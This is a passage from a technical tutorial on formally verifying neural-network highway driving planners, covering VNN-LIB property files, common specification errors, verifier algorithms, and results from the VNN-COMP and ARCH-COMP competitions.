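Negating the property reverses the condition on the outputs and leaves the input region unchanged. A counterexample to the FASTER property is a table in the region for which FASTER scores at least as high as LANE_LEFT, IDLE, LANE_RIGHT and SLOWER, so the four comparisons are joined with "and". When a property requires a manoeuvre instead of forbidding it, the comparisons are joined with "or". If the network must choose SLOWER, for example, a table is a counterexample when any other manoeuvre scores at least as high. Writing "or" in the FASTER file by mistake would produce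 false alarms, such as a table where FASTER beats LANE_RIGHT but SLOWER beats both.

### The VNN-LIB file

A VNN-LIB file accompanies the network, which is stored separately in the ONNX format. Version 2.0 of the language, which Daggitt (2025) announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, gives each number in a table its row and column, counted from zero. Following the grammar that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, the property for one varied vehicle looks like this, after an opening line with the version number:

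```
(declare-network planner
  (declare-input X real [5,5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

; ego vehicle: rightmost lane, 24 to 26 m/s
(assert (and (== X[0,0] 1.0) (== X[0,1] 1.0) (== X[0,2] 0.75)))
(assert (and (>= X[0,3] 0.3) (<= X[0,3] 0.325) (== X[0,4] 0.0)))

; vehicle 1: same lane, 65 to 80 m ahead, 2 to 5 m/s slower
(assert (and (== X[1,0] 1.0) (>= X[1,1] 0.325) (<= X[1,1] 0.4)))
(assert (and (== X[1,2] 0.0) (== X[1,4] 0.0)))
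(assert (and (>= X[1,3] -0.0625) (<= X[1,3] -0.025)))

; row 2 is empty; rows 3 and 4 need the same line
(assert (and (== X[2,0] 0.0) (== X[2,1] 0.0) (== X[2,2] 0.0)
             (== X[2,3] 0.0) (== X[2,4] 0.0)))

; counterexample: FASTER scores at least as high as all others
(assert (and (>= Y[3] Y[0]) (>= Y[3] Y[1])
             (>= Y[3] Y[2]) (>= Y[3] Y[4])))
```

The scores follow highway-env's order, from LANE_LEFT at 0 to SLOWER at 4, so FASTER is Y[3]. A counterexample must satisfy every assertion at once. If the verifier returns "unsatisfiable", no table in the region makes FASTER the top score, and the property is proved. If it returns "satisfiable", it also gives a table that does, which the reader can convert back to physical units. For example, an X[1,1] of 0.35 is 70 metres, or a gap of 65 metres between the bumpers.

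The type "real" in the declarations affects how far a proof can be trusted. Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, but many verifiers calculate as if the numbers were exact. Roy and colleagues let the writer explicitly permit exact arithmetic by declaring the type as real, though the resulting proof may not hold for the running network where rounding matters. Declaring a type such as float32 specifies the arithmetic that the network uses.

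Version 1.0 numbers the inputs in one long list, so the lead car's speed is input 8, and an index that is off by one refers to a sideways velocity instead. Version 1.0 is still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 24 benchmarks in the main track came in both versions, and that tools fell back on 1.0 when they encountered an unsupported construct.

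### From one varied vehicle to four

For four varied vehicles, the lines for the ego vehicle, vehicle 1 and the outputs stay the same. Cars replace the empty rows. In this version they may be in any lane, at speeds of 20 to 35 m/s, and no nearer than the lead car:

```
; vehicle 2: any lane, 20 to 35 m/s, no nearer than vehicle 1
(assert (and (== X[2,0] 1.0) (>= X[2,1] X[1,1]) (<= X[2,1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[2,2] -0.75) (<= X[2,2] 0.0) (== X[2,4] 0.0)))
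(assert (and (>= X[2,3] -0.075) (<= X[2,3] 0.1375)))
(assert (and (>= (+ X[0,3] X[2,3]) 0.25)
             (<= (+ X[0,3] X[2,3]) 0.4375)))
```

Vehicles 3 and 4 get the same lines, with each car no nearer than the one in the row above. The last assertion is needed because the table holds relative speeds. An interval of −6 to 11 m/s covers a car at 20 to 35 m/s for every ego speed in the region, but it also allows a car at 18 m/s when the ego vehicle travels at 24 m/s. The assertion excludes these extra cases by limiting the sum of the relative speed and the ego speed.

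Twelve of the 25 numbers now vary, up from three. The presence flags differ, so the new region doesn't contain the old one, and a network could pass with four vehicles and fail with one.

A presence flag must be exactly 1 (present) or 0 (absent). An interval from 0 to 1 also admits fractional values, which did not occur in training. The correct form is an "or" for each row, in which either the flag is 1 and the features are in range, or all five values are 0.

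The crash table shows that the simulator sorts vehicles by distance along the road, which adds more cases to verify. In that table, vehicle 1 is three lanes away and vehicle 2 only one, but vehicle 1 comes first because its x is −0.021 and vehicle 2's is −0.023. The lead car was in row 3. Because row order affects a plain network's output, a proof with the lead car in row 1 doesn't cover the same car in row 3.

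With one to four vehicles in the table and the lead car in any of the occupied rows, there are 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 arrangements. The ego vehicle may be in any of the four lanes, which makes 40 arrangements in total. When the lead car isn't in row 1, the nearer cars must be in other lanes, and some of them may be slightly behind the ego vehicle. The sorting ignores the sign of x, so "ahead" and "behind" need separate constraints.

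The file above also allows vehicles 2 and 3 to occupy the same space on the road. Ruling this out requires every pair of cars to be at least a car length apart lengthwise or a car width apart sideways. Each of the other three cars can be clear of the lead car in two ways, by being further ahead or further left. The cars in each of the three remaining pairs can be clear of each other in three ways, because either car may be the one on the left. Writing these out as separate cases gives 2³ × 3³ = 216 combinations.

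Leaving this constraint out is safe because the proof then covers more tables than it needs to. However, a counterexample may contain overlapping cars, so it makes sense to add the constraint only if that happens.

Constraints between vehicles can also include assumptions about driving. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* requires each car ahead of the lead car to be faster than the one behind it. Otherwise, the lead car might hit the car ahead and stop more sharply than its brakes allow. Unlike a ban on overlapping cars, this constraint excludes traffic that really occurs, so a report of the result should mention it.

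### Lane membership, ties and squared speeds

A car changing lanes is partly in both. One workable definition counts a car as in the ego vehicle's lane if the two would collide if the one behind drove straight ahead. For cars 2 metres wide and lanes 4 metres wide, this is a single interval, with relative y between −0.125 and 0.125. A car outside the lane has a y of −0.125 or less, or of 0.125 or more. That takes an "or" of two boxes, and three such cars need eight boxes. The specifications in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe may use "or" between boxes in this way, for inputs as well as outputs. One wide interval would be shorter to write, but it would also include cars in the ego vehicle's lane.

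The code that picks the top-scoring action determines how ties are resolved. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, a tie goes to the action with the lowest speed, so a tie between braking and accelerating is harmless. Code that takes the first top score in highway-env's list would resolve ties by choosing IDLE over FASTER and FASTER over SLOWER. To describe exactly when that code picks FASTER, the property file would require FASTER to score strictly higher than the three manoeuvres before it in the list and at least as high as SLOWER.

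The example file treats every tie as a counterexample. A proof therefore holds under any tie-breaking rule, but a reported counterexample may be a harmless tie. Avoiding strict comparisons also helps because at least one tool in the 2026 competition could not read them. Rounding makes strict and non-strict comparisons even harder to distinguish. The competition's organisers awarded points for counterexamples that missed an output condition by up to 0.0001, but did not let these overrule another tool's proof.

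The safe distance is harder to express. With v for the ego vehicle's speed and u for the lead car's, the rule forbids FASTER whenever

gap < v + 1 + (v + 2)²/8 − u²/16

The squared terms make this boundary curved, but VNN-LIB 1.0 accepts only linear conditions. Version 2.0 allows multiplication of variables, so the formula can be written directly in the file. Few verifiers can use it, though the 2026 competition included 50 nonlinear cruise-control queries that were available only in version 2.0.

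For the other verifiers, the writer can fit boxes inside the curve, as in the worked example, but each box has to cover a narrow range of speeds. Suppose a single box covered ego speeds from 20 to 30 m/s, again with a lead car 2 to 5 m/s slower. At 30 m/s, the invariant can require a gap of up to 73.4 metres, but at 20 m/s, FASTER can become acceptable from 61.25 metres. No gap meets both conditions at every speed, so the box would be empty or would contain tables to which the rule doesn't apply.

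Narrow boxes also miss some cases where the rule applies. At 26 m/s behind a car at 21 m/s, the rule forbids FASTER at gaps up to 97 metres, but the example only covers gaps up to 75. Covering the rest takes more boxes, and the verifier has to run separately on each one. IDLE needs a property too, because at gaps below 65.75 metres even holding speed breaks the rule at every speed in the region.

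Another way around the format's limits is to build the formula into the network. In a power-grid benchmark that Ladner and colleagues include, the proposers added layers that compute sines and cosines because the format had no way to write them. A planning network could get a sixth output equal to the gap minus the safe distance, and the file would only need to contain the condition that this output is negative. The network would then compute the squares, so the verifier would have to support that operation.

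### Languages that generate the file

Most of the steps so far are mechanical, but a person doing them by hand can get any of them wrong. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues present a language in which the user states the property in physical units and gives the function that normalises the inputs. A compiler then converts the units, negates the property and produces the verifier's queries. The language addresses what Daggitt et al. call the embedding gap, in which the safety argument is about metres, the network works on numbers without units, and neither theorem provers nor network verifiers are suited to linking the two.

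Their example is a car that must stay on a road 6 metres wide in a crosswind. Its controller takes the current and previous measurements of the car's sideways position, each accurate to 0.25 metres. The property requires that, if both measurements are within 3.25 metres of the road's centre, the controller's output plus twice the current measurement minus the previous one lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25.

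The network's inputs run from 0 to 1, representing −4 to 4 metres. After conversion, the limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. The output condition splits into two queries, one for values that are too low and one for values that are too high:

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75

−16x₀ + 8x₁ − y ≤ −5.25

The values 2.75 and 5.25 are hard to recognise as a limit of 1.25 on either side of zero. The property holds only if both queries are unsatisfiable, so omitting one leaves half of the property unproved.

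Vehicle also checks that the sizes of tables match and that no index points outside a table. From the same specification, it produces a training objective for the network and a statement that the theorem prover Agda can use in a proof about the whole car. Vehicle can't check whether the normalising function in the specification matches the one in the car's software. If the specification divides by 100 and the car's software divides by 200, every query will be wrong in the same way.

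Other tools do part of the same work. CAISAR, for example, writes VNN-LIB for the verifiers nnenum and α,β-CROWN, according to OCaml's *package caisar*.

### An early highway property

Researchers were writing properties about neighbouring vehicles before the format settled. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) verified a highway motion predictor with 84 inputs describing the ego vehicle's recent speeds, the nearest vehicle in each direction, and the road. The predictor output a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration. The property was that when there is a vehicle on the left, the mean of the distribution never has a large velocity to the left.

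The team trained several networks on the same data and translated each into linear constraints, some with integer variables. For most networks, they looked for the largest leftward velocity that any input in the region could produce.

| Network size | Largest leftward velocity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5.4 s |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 549 s |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 646 s |
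| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 13,351 s |
| 4 × 60 | None found before the time limit | |
| 4 × 60, asked only about 3 m/s | Never above 3 m/s | 11,060 s |

Cheng and colleagues report that not all of the networks guaranteed the property, but they don't state the limit each had to meet. At 3 m/s, the only limit they mention, all six pass. At 1 m/s, the two smallest pass, the next three fail, and the result for the largest is unknown. Networks trained on similar data evidently had different worst cases.

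Results for the largest network also show that the wording of a property affects verification time. The search for an exact maximum ran out of time, while the yes-or-no question about 3 m/s took about three hours. A safety requirement usually needs only the yes-or-no answer.

A limit on the mean doesn't protect the car on the left if the self-driving car's software samples from the distribution or picks one of its peaks. If the distribution gives a 70% chance to staying in lane and a 30% chance to moving left at 2.5 m/s, in a full lane change into the other car, its mean is 0.75 m/s, which is only a gentle drift.

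### How specifications go wrong

If the region includes impossible traffic, the verifier returns counterexamples that are false alarms. Converted back to metres, they show two overlapping cars, a car driving backwards or a vehicle that is half present. Adding a constraint excludes such cases, but every constraint also shrinks what the proof covers. Before adding one, the writer should be able to explain why no real table could violate it.

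An empty region is more dangerous because the result looks like a successful verification. Suppose someone starts with the crash table, moves the lead car to row 1 with an x of at least 0.325, and leaves vehicle 3 at its recorded 0.088. The sorting constraints then require 0.325 to be no greater than 0.088. No table satisfies them, so the verifier returns "unsatisfiable" for any network, even one that always chooses FASTER. To check for this, one can delete the output conditions and run the file again. If the region is not empty, the verifier should return "satisfiable", with an ordinary traffic situation as the example.

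Ranges can also be too narrow. The worked example fixes the lead car's y and sideways velocity at exactly 0, so a car 10 centimetres off the centre of its lane is outside the region. Allowing half a metre on either side would mean a y from −0.03125 to 0.03125. The verifier does not detect that a region is too narrow, and narrow regions tend to be quick to prove. The writer can check for this by picking out the decisions in recorded drives that the requirement was meant to cover and counting how many fall inside the region.

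Wrong units can cause errors in both directions. In the Farama Foundation's sample configuration, x runs from −100 to 100 metres. Someone using that scale would convert 65 to 80 metres into 0.65 to 0.8, but those values correspond to 130 to 160 metres for the network in the example. FASTER is acceptable at that distance, so verifying a good network might produce counterexamples in which it drives correctly.

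Leaving x in metres is worse, because the simulator never produces an x above 1. The verifier would analyse inputs of 65 to 80, which the network never receives, so neither answer would mean anything. The writer can catch both mistakes by checking whether a recorded table with a known distance satisfies the input conditions.

A network's outputs may not mean what their names or scores suggest. ACAS Xu, a widely used set of benchmark networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, selects the advisory with the lowest score. Copying the comparisons from the FASTER file would therefore test when an advisory is the network's last choice. In highway-env, FASTER and SLOWER change a target speed, so SLOWER can make the car accelerate if its speed is still below the lowered target. FASTER can't raise a target that is already at its maximum, and the property can't exclude this case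 because the table has no column for the target speed.

Replaying a counterexample in the simulator for one second exposes such a mismatch, because the car's speed changes in the wrong direction or not at all. A proof gives no counterexample to replay, so the writer has to test the manoeuvres separately by triggering each one at several speeds and measuring what the car does.

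## Choosing and running a verifier

More than a dozen programs can read a property file like the one for FASTER. They combine a few methods: bounding the network's output, splitting the problem when the bound is too loose, and encoding the network exactly for a general-purpose solver. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to show each of these by hand:

```
h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
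h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y  = 2.8 − h₁ − h₂
```

Both inputs range from −1 to 1. Let y be the score of SLOWER minus the score of FASTER. The property is that y is always positive, which is true because h₁ + h₂ never exceeds 2, so y never falls below 0.8. A verifier has to prove this from the formulas.

### Bounding the output

Many verifiers look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. A common method is projected gradient descent, which starts from a random input, moves it step by step in the direction that lowers y, and returns it to the region whenever it leaves. In the small network, three quarters of the starting points end up at x₁ = 1, where y is 0.8. The rest don't move, because both hidden units are zero there and y is flat. Neither outcome proves the property, since the search visits only a few points.

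Interval bound propagation covers all the points at once by passing ranges through the network. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between −1.2 and 2.8. A lower bound of −1.2 doesn't settle the question. The bound is this low because it is calculated with both hidden units at 2, which is impossible, since h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1. The intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x₂.

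Linear bound propagation keeps track of this dependence by replacing each ReLU with straight lines above and below it. When the input z of a hidden unit ranges from −2 to 2, the line from (−2, 0) to (2, 2) never falls below the ReLU, so h ≤ z/2 + 1. Substituting this for both units gives

y ≥ 2.8 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = 0.8 − x₁

The x₂ terms cancel. The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 1, where it is −0.2. This is much closer to the true minimum than −1.2, but it still doesn't prove the property. It doesn't give a counterexample either, because −0.2 is a value of the line, not the network.

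The same calculation works for large networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes it for the verifier α,β-CROWN. The program searches for coefficients a and a constant b such that F(x) ≥ a·x + b throughout the box. The minimum of the right-hand side is easy to find by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if its coefficient is negative. If this minimum is above zero, the proof is complete.

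When a hidden unit raises the output, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU. The bound h ≥ αz is valid for any α between 0 and 1, and α-CROWN, one component of the program, adjusts α by gradient ascent to get the best final bound.

Other tools pass geometric shapes through the network. A zonotope, for example, consists of a centre and a list of directions in which a point may move by a limited amount. Two hidden units can share a direction, so the shape records that x₂ raises one and lowers the other. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, while NNV and nnenum use star sets, which add linear constraints on how far the point may move.

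### Splitting an inconclusive problem

If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier can divide the region and bound each piece separately. This is branch and bound. Suppose it cuts the small network's region at x₁ = 0. In the right half, the input of each hidden unit ranges from −1 to 2, so the upper line becomes h ≤ (2/3)(z + 1), and

y ≥ 2.8 − (4/3)(x₁ + 1)

At x₁ = 1 this is 0.13. In the left half, z ranges from −2 to 1, the line is h ≤ (z + 2)/3, and the bound on y is 1.47. Both values are positive and the two halves cover the whole region, which proves the property.

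| Method | Region | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Whole | −1.2 |
| Linear bounds | Whole | −0.2 |
| Linear bounds | x₁ from −1 to 0 | 1.47 |
| Linear bounds | x₁ from 0 to 1 | 0.13 |
| True minimum | Whole | 0.8 |

Whether splitting helps can depend on which input the verifier cuts. With interval bounds alone, cutting x₁ never works, because the piece that touches x₁ = 1 still has a bound of −1.2. Cutting x₂ into four equal strips gives a bound of 0.3 in every strip. Verifiers therefore use heuristics to choose which input to cut.

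The verifier can also split on a hidden unit, handling the inputs where the unit is zero separately from those where it is positive. If h₁ is zero, the linear bound on y is 0.8. If h₁ is positive, it equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, but the approximation of h₂ still leaves a bound of −0.2. Splitting on h₂ as well removes the last approximation. Then y is either 2.8 − 2x₁ or 2.8 − x₁ − x₂, and both are at least 0.8.

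Splitting on the units took three cases, while splitting the input took two. But two units can produce at most four cases, so the process must end, and with exact arithmetic the verifier is complete. Splitting the input has no such limit, so if the true minimum were exactly zero, the verifier could keep cutting smaller pieces along x₁ = 1 without ever reaching a positive bound.

Only unstable units, whose input can be either negative or positive within the region, need splitting. If x₁ ranges from 0.5 to 1 and x₂ from −0.2 to 0.2, both units are always positive and the linear bound is exact. One of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses a program called Relusplitter to rewrite a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to verify.

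### Exact encodings

Mixed-integer programming describes the network by linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a hidden unit with z between −2 and 2, the encoding adds a variable d that is 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2d, h ≤ z + 2(1 − d)

With d = 1 the constraints force h = z, and with d = 0 they force h = 0. A solver that minimises y under these constraints returns 0.8. If d could take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two constraints together would give h ≤ z/2 + 1, the same line as before, and the minimum would again be −0.2. Solvers typically start from this relaxed problem and then branch on d, much like a verifier that splits on neurons. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN uses this encoding but replaces the 2s with tight bounds from its own propagation.

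NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, uses satisfiability solving, which treats the state of each unit, positive or zero, as a logical variable. To refute the small network's property, it would have to find an input with y ≤ 0. If both units are positive, this requires x₁ ≥ 1.4, which is out of range, so the solver records that they can't both be positive. If only h₁ is positive, x₁ + x₂ would have to be at least 2.8, which is also impossible. If h₁ is zero, y is at least 0.8. No combination remains, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". In a large network, one recorded conflict can rule out many later combinations without further calculation.

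Li and colleagues argue in their tutorial that general satisfiability solvers and mixed-integer encodings typically scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors. α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. Some of the tutorial's writers develop α,β-CROWN, so they aren't neutral, but competition results support their argument.

### Matching the method to a planning network

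The FASTER property with one varied vehicle has only three varying inputs. Halving each input's range four times produces 4,096 boxes, which a graphics processor can handle in one batch, so splitting inputs is a natural first choice. Each additional input, split just as finely, multiplies the number of boxes by 16. Splitting on neurons usually works better for wide regions with many varying inputs and for large networks. PyRAT uses input splits for smaller problems and neuron splits for larger ReLU networks. CORA does both at the same time.

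To prove that a planning network never gives FASTER the highest score, the verifier must show for each piece of the region that at least one of the other four manoeuvres scores higher. That manoeuvre can be SLOWER in one piece and IDLE in another. It helps to bound the difference between two scores, as in the small network, rather than each score separately, because terms that the scores share then cancel.

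Fewer verifiers support networks with attention. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT support transformers, but Bright, a newer verifier from the University of Kent, handles only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. Even the competition's transformer benchmark uses models with only two or three layers, and its proposers replaced one standard operation in them to make verification easier.

Teuber and colleagues built NCubeV for the network part of their invariant-based method. It can handle the quadratic safe-distance formula because it checks polynomial conditions on ReLU networks. It approximates the curved boundary with linear conditions, passes the simpler queries to a linear verifier, and reasons exactly about the regions that may contain counterexamples. α,β-CROWN is an alternative if the formula is built into the network, because it can also bound multiplication.

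### Results from the verifier competitions

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, gives a tool 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. Timeouts score nothing. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 16 benchmarks in the main track. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools on 24 benchmarks. The table lists the seven tools from 2025 and Vibecheck, which came second in 2026.

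| Tool | Main method | 2025 score (maximum 1,600) | 2026 score (maximum 2,400) | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds and splitting | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | Satisfiability solving with bounds | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 94 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes and splitting | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes and splitting | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1 |
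| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 0 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 489.3 | 58 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 593.3 | 450.8 | 2 |
| Vibecheck | Several, including linear bounds | – | 2,278.6 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN also scored 600 out of 600 in the 2026 extended track, so no tool beat it on any of the six benchmarks there, including the nonlinear cruise-control queries. Vibecheck's developers produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

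The ranking is only a rough guide for a planning network because most of the benchmarks concern images, text or other systems, and many teams adjust their settings for each benchmark. The closest match is ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft-advisory networks. Each network has five inputs, five output scores and 300 hidden units. Verifying its properties originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished, but the competition now allows only 116 seconds for each property.

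A simple method is often enough. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, runs projected gradient descent and then computes linear bounds without splitting. In 2026 it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 main-track problems, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. For a narrow region and a small planner, this method may prove or disprove the property within seconds.

### Closed-loop verification over a limited time

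To check a sequence of decisions, a closed-loop tool starts from a set of possible positions and speeds. It bounds the network's output over this set, then uses the equations of motion to enclose every state the cars can reach before the next decision. That enclosure becomes the starting set for the next step. If no enclosure up to the time limit contains an unsafe state, the tool has proved the property. But each enclosure is slightly too large, and the excess carries over into every later step.

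In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four such tools on 12 benchmarks. In the adaptive-cruise-control benchmark, one lead car brakes in front of an ego vehicle, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the ego vehicle's acceleration. The network's inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego vehicle's speed, and the distance and relative speed between the cars. It updates its output every 0.1 s.

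| Quantity | Starting range |
|---|---|
| Lead car's position | 90 to 110 m |
| Lead car's speed | 32 to 32.2 m/s |
| Ego vehicle's position | 10 to 11 m |
| Ego vehicle's speed | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Both accelerations | 0 |

The lead car then receives a command to brake at 2 m/s², and the question is whether a collision can occur within 5 seconds. The formal condition is stricter and requires the distance to stay at or above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the ego vehicle's speed, a total of 52 metres at 30 m/s. All four tools proved this condition on the same hardware.

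| Tool | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | Proved | 3.176 s |
| CROWN-Reach | Proved | 2.920 s |
| JuliaReach | Proved | 0.492 s |
| immrax | Proved, with continuous control | 0.120 s |

The time for immrax isn't directly comparable, because the tool assumes that the network updates its output continuously. This assumption can also change the verification result. On a pendulum benchmark, immrax refuted a property that the other three tools had proved.

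The cruise-control property is also easy to satisfy. From the worst starting position, an ego vehicle that held its speed at 30.2 m/s would still be about 67 metres behind the lead car after 5 seconds. If both cars continued in the same way, the ego vehicle would break the distance rule at about 6.6 seconds and hit the lead car a little after 10. A proof for 5 seconds therefore can't distinguish a network that brakes properly from one that doesn't respond at all.

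The starting speeds vary by only 0.2 m/s. Covering speeds from 20 to 35 m/s for both cars in steps of that size would require 5,625 runs. At the run times in the table, they would take about 46 minutes with JuliaReach or 5 hours with CORA. Some combinations of speeds would probably take longer, and others would break the rule from the start.

These tools soon become slow or fail as systems get harder. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes on a quadrotor benchmark, after dividing the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach couldn't prove the required property. In a cart-and-pole benchmark, where the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, CORA proved the property only after its team shrank each starting range to 40% of its width. None of the benchmark networks has more than a thousand neurons.

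When a network chooses manoeuvres, the tool has to follow both IDLE and SLOWER if the enclosure is wide enough that either might have the top score. Five decisions with two possibilities each make 32 branches. The closest benchmark is VerticalCAS, where a network picks one of nine climb or descent advisories every second. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach supports this kind of system directly, so both teams wrote special algorithms for it. CROWN-Reach handles it by checking at each step that only one advisory is possible.

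### Scenarios with several agents

Verse is a Python framework for closed-loop analysis of several interacting vehicles, or agents. The user writes each agent's decision rules, a map and a model of what each agent can sense. Verse then builds a tree of possible developments (Li, Braught and colleagues, *Verse*, 2026). Each branch is one combination of the agents' current modes, such as cruising or changing lane, and Verse checks the safety conditions as it builds the tree. It expands only combinations that the agents can reach, which keeps the tree far smaller than the set of all combinations.

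In the largest car example, with seven cars on five parallel lanes, Verse explored 37 combinations of modes in 90 seconds on a laptop. It took 6.2 seconds to verify that three cars on a straight three-lane road were safe. When Li and colleagues changed one line of the program to put the same three cars on a curved road, Verse found a possible violation after one car moved left, so a safety proof for a straight road can't be assumed to hold on a curved one.

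Verse was also compared with JuliaReach on a line of cars. The first car brakes, and each of the others brakes when any car ahead is within 18 metres. Each car must stay at least 1 metre from the one ahead. The true smallest separation is between 11.5 and 12.9 metres.

| Cars | Mode combinations explored by Verse | Verse's time | Separation Verse proved | JuliaReach's time | Separation JuliaReach proved |
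|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 1.84 s | 11.13 m | 77.5 s | 11.88 m |
| 3 | 7 of 27 | 6.22 s | 7.70 m | 242.6 s | 11.90 m |
| 4 | 11 of 81 | 21.50 s | 4.26 m | 446.8 s | 11.97 m |

Verse is 21 to 42 times faster here, but its bound worsens by about 3.4 metres with each added car. This happens because Verse encloses states in boxes, so uncertainty about when one car brakes accumulates from each car to the one behind. If the trend continued, a fifth car would reduce the proved separation to about 0.8 metres, and Verse would fail to prove a requirement that the cars actually satisfy by more than 10 metres.

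The cars in these examples follow hand-written rules, not a planning network. With a network, the analysis would need a network verifier at every decision to determine which manoeuvres are possible. Verse also assumes that agents influence one another only when they change mode, so it cannot model a car that continuously adjusts its speed to the distance to the car ahead. DryVR, the engine behind most of these results, uses simulations to estimate how far nearby trajectories can drift apart, so the proof depends on that estimate.

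### Choosing between the three kinds of analysis

| Analysis | What a proof covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Single-decision query | One decision, for every table in the input region | The network and a property file |
| Closed-loop analysis over a limited time | Every moment up to the time limit, from the stated starting ranges | Also equations of motion and assumptions about how the other vehicles drive |
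| Invariant-based proof | Driving of any length, from any state that satisfies the invariant | Also a theorem-prover proof about the permitted actions, and a query covering the whole invariant |

A single-decision query takes the least work of the three and makes the fewest assumptions about the world. The verification run for an invariant-based proof can also be short, as Teuber and colleagues showed with their cruise-control networks. Most of the work in such a proof is done by people, who have to find an invariant and prove it. The query is also broader, because it must cover every state the car could be in.

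For a highway planner, single-decision queries derived from an invariant are a sensible place to start. The FASTER property is one such query. If the network fails it, the invariant-based proof fails too, and the developers learn this before they start work with the theorem prover. A pass covers one piece of the larger query.

Closed-loop analysis is more useful when nobody has found a suitable invariant or when the requirement has a deadline, such as returning to the right lane within five seconds. The analysed period should then extend past the end of the manoeuvre, because a car can be on course for a crash when a short analysis ends, as in the cruise-control benchmark.

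### Acting on the answer

When a verifier reports that a property holds, the user should check what kind of method produced the result. SobolBox can report "unsatisfiable" after sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. One of NNV's methods gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Neither result is the kind of proof a safety argument needs. The record of a proof should include the network file, the property file, and the verifier's version and settings, because a retrained network needs a new run.

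After the verifier finds a counterexample, the first step is to run the input through the network with the car's software and confirm that FASTER has the top score. The next step is to place the vehicles in a simulator as the counterexample specifies and let the network drive for several seconds. The lead car must brake as hard as the requirement allows, because ordinary simulated traffic may never brake that hard, which would make the replay look harmless.

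The ego vehicle's braking matters just as much. Suppose a counterexample has a gap of 65 metres, an ego speed of 26 m/s and a lead speed of 21 m/s, and the network accelerates for one second while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle then brakes at its guaranteed 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 97 metres to stop safely, so it would crash. If the simulated ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it needs only 48 metres and stops in time. The counterexample is valid in both cases, because the requirement assumes the ego vehicle brakes at no more than 4 m/s².

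If the replay ends in a crash, the developers can fix the failure by retraining the network or by adding a supervisor that blocks the action. They then have to run the verifier again, because removing one counterexample may leave others in the region. For ReLU networks of moderate size, NNV can compute all the counterexamples, so the developers can see whether they occur only in a narrow band of speeds or across the region.

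The easiest response to a timeout or an "unknown" is to try a complete tool or a different kind of splitting. If that fails, the user can divide the region into bands of speed or distance and run the verifier on each separately. It may prove some bands, and the remaining ones show where the difficulty lies. The user can also narrow the region, provided the report of the result states the narrower ranges.

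Simplifying the network can help more than giving the verifier more time. Ladner and colleagues include results for α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of an image classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The verifier timed out on 6.6% of them, and on 14.3% for a wider version of the same network. The way a network is trained can also affect verification time. In a robot-navigation benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues report, CORA took 412 seconds for a conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds for one whose training had included uncertainty about the robot's state.

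### Rounding errors and verifier bugs

Computers round numbers, so the same counterexample in the 2025 competition sometimes violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. The tolerance raised SobolBox's count of wrong answers from 55 to 437 because more counterexamples counted as valid, and these contradicted more of the tool's claimed proofs.

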